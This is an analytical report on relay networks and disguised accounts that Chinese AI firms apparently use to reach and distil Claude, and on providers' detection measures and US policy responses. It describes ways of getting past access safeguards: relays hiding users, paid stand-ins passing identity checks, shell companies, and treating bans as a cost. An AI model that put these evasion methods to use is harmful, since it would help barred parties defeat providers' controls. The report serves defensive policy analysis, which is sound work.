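The September report also describes arrangements with no close equivalent in the chip trade. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if they came from Kimi, Moonshot's model. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with selected customers.

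These customers didn't know they were using Claude, so they weren't trying to evade Anthropic's screening. One of them, whom Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on a single person and asked for an analysis of that person's behaviour. Anthropic had therefore served someone it would never have accepted as a customer. In export-control terms, the intermediary was the only party that knew both the supplier and the end user.

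MiniMax comes closest to owning its own Brook. Anthropic says MiniMax runs a relay through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The relay sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the relay to collect conversations for training. That may be right, but the selection of models is weak evidence for it. Customers in China can get Chinese models without a relay, so a relay run purely for profit might also sell only Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

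SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It didn't need an account to do this, so even a perfect customer check at Anthropic would not have found it. The Keelung chip case probably had a similar weakness, with a genuine first buyer and a false statement at the next sale. But a vendor can sell the same transcript to every AI company in China, whereas the 50 servers can have only one owner at a time.

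### Counting relays from outside

Anthropic sees only its own customers. Team Cymru, a firm that monitors internet traffic for security threats, scanned the internet for servers that run relay software. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the firm confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so persuading one or two hosting companies to act would not remove most of the relays.

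The sevenfold rise to 80,000 may overstate the growth in relays, because Team Cymru kept searching and may have found many that already existed. The count also doesn't measure how busy each server is. Some servers could belong to small teams that share a subscription, and a team outside China could run the same software.

Team Cymru could see which addresses connected to one cluster of relays in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong contacted 304 relays there, or about 13 per relay. Over eight days in late August, they uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. This confirms heavy use from China, but the number of users is unclear because a whole office may share one address and one person may use several.

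Team Cymru also found 17 relays that sent data directly to Anthropic. The relays uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't read the requests or answers, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was distilling a model. A company that wants long answers to copy would expect to download more. The ratio better fits a company that uses Claude to grade its own model's work, since it would send long texts and get short verdicts. It also better fits an ordinary programmer's coding assistant, which may resend the conversation and several files with each request.

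### Organised extraction or ordinary customers?

The US government describes the relays mainly as a tool for distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

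The agencies name models from four American developers, so the problem extends well beyond Claude. But they give volumes only in general terms, and they infer that distillation is the "core" from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Some details are also inconsistent. The advisory dates DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models from late 2024 to mid-2025, but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. Later versions of V3 could have used it, but only if collection continued after the stated dates.

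Qian argues that the White House, in an April 2026 memo, and Anthropic, in its February account, both misread the relay market as something a few Chinese laboratories had designed for distillation. She describes a much larger public trade whose customers include professors, students, hobbyists and programmers at ordinary companies. Different people supply the accounts, run the relays and resell the access, and hardly anyone controls the whole chain. Her evidence, from public listings, prices and user discussions, shows that this ordinary market exists and roughly how it works, but not what share of the traffic belongs to it.

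China's Ministry of State Security also treats ordinary developers as the relays' users. In June 2026 it warned them that some relays store data without adequate encryption and might leak or sell it, though it described the market as having both legitimate and unreliable operators. The ministry was worried about Chinese data leaving the country, not about American companies' terms, but its warning supports Qian's description of the customers.

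Most relay customers could be ordinary developers even if most of the traffic comes from AI companies. If relays served 20,000 programmers who each sent 50 requests a day, and one AI company that sent 3 million, the programmers would be more than 99.99% of the customers but send only a quarter of the requests. If there were 200,000 programmers, they would send more than three-quarters. Nobody has published the total number of relay users or requests, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

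The two groups also share accounts. In February, Anthropic described one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In September, it found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If a relay sells its records, a student's homework questions may end up in a training set. Qian's point still matters for policy, because if the government shut down distillation at all six companies, the relays would keep most of their customers, and people with dangerous aims could still use them.

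The companies are accused of using disguised accounts to distil models whose owners forbid it. Distillation itself is a standard technique. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, OpenAI offers customers tools for doing it, and the American advisory calls it legitimate and useful. The companies could say this in their defence, but it wouldn't rebut Anthropic's detailed evidence for the accusation.

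### How much distillation has helped

The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation on this scale makes developing an advanced model much faster and cheaper. But the counts of exchanges don't measure how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation.

CNAS, for example, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used in training R1, and concludes that even if the extracted tokens were divided among the three companies, the amount would be larger "by orders of magnitude". An equal division would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many as R1's examples. But DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges. At the roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that the estimate implies,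 these would contain 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's examples. At the same rate, the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek in July would contain at least 113 billion. The comparison with R1 therefore fits DeepSeek's activity in 2026 much better than the campaign to which CNAS applied it.

CNAS also argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation unless it worked. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, a pattern that distillation might produce. CNAS acknowledges that the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers had concentrated on the most useful skills.

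A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. According to CNAS, outside researchers lack the original model and both datasets, and even if they had them, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

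## How do AI companies detect disguised customers, and how well does it work?

Brook's account passed the American AI company's sign-up check because everything Brook said about itself was true. After that, the company can catch Brook only by what the account does. The company has plenty of evidence, but millions of honest customers also send requests, and some of them behave oddly too.

### Signs in a single account

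In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI ask American developers to watch for unusual requests, accounts, networks and behaviour. The table lists the main signs, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, with a possible innocent explanation for each.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
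| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | One person has to sleep, but a relay's customers don't all sleep at once | A programmer leaves software running overnight |
| A single subscription used as heavily as a large company would use it | Many people may be sharing it | An enthusiast runs several automated projects |
| A new account that reaches its limit almost at once | The operator had work waiting, perhaps from an account that the company closed | A customer has switched from a rival |
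| Several accounts that act together | One operator may control them all | They belong to colleagues |
| A sudden change in identifying data | Someone else may have taken over the account | The customer is travelling or has a new laptop |

A relay can hide much of this. According to CNAS, bought accounts conceal who the user is, servers in other countries conceal where requests come from, and ordinary customers' requests make the overall pattern look normal. The relay can't hide the requests themselves, because the model has to read them, but a single request rarely reveals much. In one example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might do. The request became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

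### Why linked accounts reveal more

Suppose that Brook runs 100 accounts for Lantern. All the figures here are invented.

| | One account | All 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 240 | 24,000 |
| Active hours per day | Just under 5 | 24 |
| Payment | One valid card | Five cards, each paying for 20 accounts |
| Timing | Starts at an ordinary hour | The 20 accounts on a card start in the same minute, and the next 20 take over when they stop |
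| Content | A question about some data | The same narrow task, reworded thousands of times |

Together, these accounts send about 17 requests a minute, day and night, but an employee who reviewed them one at a time would probably clear every one.

Timing alone would be a poor way to find the group. If two unrelated accounts have a 1-in-60 chance of starting in the same minute on any given day, their chance of doing so three days in a row is 1 in 216,000. But if the company has a million accounts, there are about 500 billion pairs, and about 2.3 million unrelated pairs would match by coincidence. The 20 accounts on one card make only 190 pairs, with fewer than 0.001 coincidental matches expected. Three days of shared timing among these accounts therefore make a common operator very likely. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* accordingly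 advises companies to compare account, payment, network and request data.

Shared payment cards and matching schedules show that accounts belong together, much as shared contact details might connect two buyers of servers, but they don't show that the operator is barred. An honest employer could also pay for 20 staff accounts with one card and start their automated jobs at nine every morning. To identify a barred operator, the AI company needs other evidence, such as requests that closely match what a rival would want for training.

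### Closing accounts

Closing an account immediately blocks further requests from it. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude bans, reports that Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The company received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 closures.

About 11% of the appeals therefore succeeded, or 0.4% of all closures. Neither figure is the error rate for closures. The 11% covers only the 3.5% of closures that were appealed, and the people who appealed probably had better cases than the rest. The 0.4% counts only reversals, but some honest customers would have given up, and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected others. If 11% of all closures were mistakes, about 1.2 million accounts would be affected.

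The total also covers every kind of violation. 袁 describes a user in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, who at first wrote to it only in English for fear of discovery. The user kept the account for more than a year, then lost it because the system judged them to be under 18, not because of their location.

A relay can treat account closures as a running cost. CNAS found one operator that lists the cost of bans among its business expenses. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, a December 2026 ChinaTalk investigation, Cheng interviewed a Chinese software entrepreneur who had lost nearly 20 accounts and, for a while, bought a new one each time. Closures do more damage to an honest customer who has built a business around one account and has no supplier of replacements.

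### Identity checks

Anthropic introduced identity checks for Claude in April 2026. They require a physical government document and may also require a live selfie. The company told Business Insider that the checks applied to "a small number of cases" with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. A privacy policy that took effect in July also allows for a template of the user's facial geometry. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic presented this as a way for users with flagged accounts to appeal before losing them.

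That helps a wrongly suspected customer, but the check also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, digital IDs and temporary paper documents, so some honest people will have no acceptable ID. Persona, an outside company, holds the images. Anthropic says it doesn't copy them or use them to train models, and that its contract limits what Persona may do with them. Users still have reason to worry about a leak, because they can't replace their face as they would a stolen password. The messaging platform Discord dropped a plan to use Persona for age checks after users objected to one of Persona's investors and a security investigation found some of Persona's code exposed online. Persona fixed the exposure and dismissed the users' concerns as conspiracies.

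The checks also fail in much the same way as the manufacturer's check on Brook. Cheng found that resellers pay people in Indonesia a dollar or two to open Claude accounts and complete the checks for buyers in China. The document is genuine and the face matches it, but someone else will use the account. In November an Indonesian publication counted 28 online offers of help with the checks, from 16 sellers, with prices starting at about $10. The people who lend their names could later be linked to whatever a stranger did with the account.

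One seller warned buyers that Anthropic might close their accounts immediately after they passed the identity check. Early closures make these checks more useful than the low price of passing them suggests. Another seller charged $20 for verification and $180 a month for an account, so the verification fee adds about 1% to the cost of an account that lasts a year, but 11% if Anthropic closes it after a month. Identity checks therefore work best when the company also detects misuse quickly.

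Reviewers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a passport. Anthropic's policy depends on where users are and who owns their company, not on their nationality. After an updated version took effect on November 12, some users reported losing their accounts when they verified with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The users who lost their accounts may have been in China, but if Anthropic based its decision on the passport alone, it would have shut out Chinese citizens living in countries it serves.

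Checking individuals does not catch a relay that signs up as a business. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* cites a report that resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. To detect these shell companies, the AI company needs to find out who is behind the customer, as an exporter would.

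### Sharing indicators

If Brook divided its 100 accounts equally among four companies, each would see 25 accounts and 6,000 requests a day. The advisory therefore recommends that model developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between them compare their data. They could exchange network addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

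According to CNAS, relay operators replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update a list of their addresses, and the hosting companies they use also carry honest businesses' traffic. CNAS also proposes sharing hashes of suspicious requests, which are short codes calculated from the text. Two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same text without showing it to each other, as technology platforms already do with terrorist material. But an ordinary hash changes completely if a single word changes, and distillers send many variations of a request. The companies would need a method that gives similar texts similar codes, which would also reveal more about what customers had written.

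Competition law may also restrict what the companies exchange, as it may for sellers of servers, and the Stored Communications Act limits the disclosure of customers' messages and records. The act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether this covers sharing across the industry. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to state in guidance that companies may share signals that don't include message content. It suggests building the exchange on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had begun to share such information but, as of June, did not include xAI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory calls for sharing but doesn't name anyone to organise it or specify what legal protection participants would need.

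Sharing could also spread mistakes about honest customers, as it could among sellers of servers.

### Weakening the answers

The agencies' most disputed recommendation is to secretly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to Help Net Security, a company can shorten the reasoning a model shows, reach the same correct answer by different routes, vary the style, or pass the request to a weaker model. A distiller whose account is closed opens another, but one that doesn't notice the altered answers keeps paying for material that is less useful for training.

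Some of these methods are riskier for honest customers than others. A customer may hardly notice a change of style, but a weaker model could miss an error in a contract or a program. The milder methods also do little against a company that uses Claude to grade its own model's work, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. A grade may be a single number, so the only effective change would be to make it wrong.

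It is unclear how certain a company should be before it acts. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" distillation, while Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the measure as applying to high-confidence cases. The difference could decide whether most of the people affected are guilty. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's million accounts are distilling its model:

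| Standard | Distillers caught | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 90%, or 900 | 0.5%, or about 5,000 | 85% |
| High confidence | 60%, or 600 | 0.01%, or about 100 | 14% |

The rates are invented, but as in name screening, honest customers far outnumber the rest.

Secrecy makes these errors hard to correct. Customers who lose an account can appeal, but those who receive worse answers may blame the model or themselves, so the company doesn't learn of its mistake. SecureWorld adds that, now that the recommendation is public, honest heavy users may wonder whether they are being given worse answers. Researchers who test models are particularly exposed to these errors because they often send thousands of similar requests. The agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes, but companies can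 do this only if they know who those people are.

Distillers may notice secret changes to answers sooner than anyone else. The agencies themselves say that Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting such countermeasures, whereas a small law firm has nothing comparable. This is a strong argument for limiting secret changes to confirmed cases and using open measures, such as a usage limit or an identity check, when the AI company only suspects a customer.

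Another option is differential privacy, which adds controlled random variation to a model's output to make the model harder to copy. It doesn't require the company to identify distillers, but stronger protection can make the answers less accurate for everyone. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that won't make Claude worse for legitimate customers, but it hasn't published a test showing that they achieve this.

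### Is disguised use falling?

No AI company appears to have published the share of disguised customers it misses, the share of honest customers it wrongly suspects, or a measured fall in disguised use. Companies report how many accounts they closed and how many exchanges they traced, but those totals rise both when detection improves and when there is more disguised use to detect.

According to 袁, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion. The figure covers all violations, so the part from disguised customers is unknown, and it excludes violators Anthropic never identified. But it shows that violators often paid for a substantial amount of service before Anthropic identified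 them.

Companies could estimate how many they miss. If two detection methods work independently, and one finds $a$ disguised accounts, the other finds $b$, and $m$ accounts appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N=\frac{a\times b}{m}$$

With 1,000 accounts on one list, 800 on the other and 400 on both, the estimated total would be 2,000. The two methods together found 1,400, so they missed about 600. If careless operators are easy for both methods to find, the true number missed will be higher. A company could also have testers open disguised accounts and count how many its staff discovered, much as Britain's financial regulator tests screening systems with names from sanctions lists.

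Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic began a wave of account closures on October 1 that hit users in Russia, Hong Kong and mainland China. Some of the Russians had paid $200 a month and connected through the same foreign address for more than a year. Anthropic was therefore finding customers it had missed for a long time, but users' complaints aren't enough to work out what share of disguised customers it found.

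Prices could be a useful measure, because effective enforcement should make disguised access more expensive. In May, Qian found relays selling access at 70–90% below the official price. The account that Cheng saw on offer in late November cost $200 for the first month, including verification, the same as Anthropic's $200 subscription. These figures don't establish that prices rose, because Qian's are for access shared through a relay, while Cheng's is for a whole account and comes from a single seller. DT Next's October report describes a rapidly expanding market.

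Some buyers are clearly having more trouble. One researcher Cheng interviewed lost two accounts, then paid about $190 for a third that he never managed to use. The entrepreneur who kept replacing his accounts has added three for Google's Gemini and may spend more there if he loses another. Inc. Russia reports that many Russian users are moving to OpenAI, which doesn't serve Russia either. Anthropic could therefore reduce disguised use of Claude without reducing disguised use of American models overall.

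Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, is more optimistic. He argues that distilled models may not keep their strength as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This may be true of later models if their developers can't get fresh answers to copy, but models already trained keep their capabilities.

### Would penalties work better?

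Tom Uren argued in Lawfare in July 2026 that the market will outlast all of these measures. Ordinary customers keep the relays in business, and the records that AI companies buy for distillation are a by-product. He expects resellers to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban as long as the trade is profitable. The June controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably have stopped distillation of those models, but only by stopping everyone from using them.

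CNAS had proposed a tougher approach a month earlier. It wants BIS to put foreign relay operators on the Entity List, other agencies to prosecute those who sell fraudulent accounts, and the Treasury to warn banks about their payments. The Entity List would be weak on its own, because BIS doesn't treat answering a request over the internet as an export. CNAS therefore also wants the president to use emergency economic powers to forbid Americans from providing AI services to named foreign companies. Relay operators would face financial sanctions first, followed by Chinese AI developers if they continued. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would provide for a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions.

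Feldman and two co-authors, who also want the US government to pursue the resellers, describe about six that work from one Beijing office building and advertise openly. American police can't arrest them there, which is evidently a bigger obstacle than finding them. A single case can also involve several countries. Microsoft's December 2024 lawsuit over a service that resold stolen access to AI models named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

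A sanctioned relay could open its next account under another name, so sanctions would also depend on the checks they are supposed to strengthen. CNAS wants BIS to tell companies to look more closely at new intermediaries that share staff, servers or payment channels with a sanctioned one, which would help catch careless operators. Sanctions would give American companies a legal duty in place of a private policy, and could make it harder for relays to receive payments.

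Uren thinks penalties on named AI companies are more promising, a view close to CNAS's. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and business in the United States, so it has much more to lose than a reseller with a few rented servers. But he doubts whether Washington would accept the diplomatic consequences. In June, Reuters reported that the government had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List but held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless and threatened "firm countermeasures" if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. Inc. Russia reports that a Chinese regulator also summoned the seven companies Anthropic had accused,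 but doesn't say what the regulator told them.

Even if the threat of sanctions stopped Alibaba, the largest distiller Anthropic has identified, the relays would keep their other customers.
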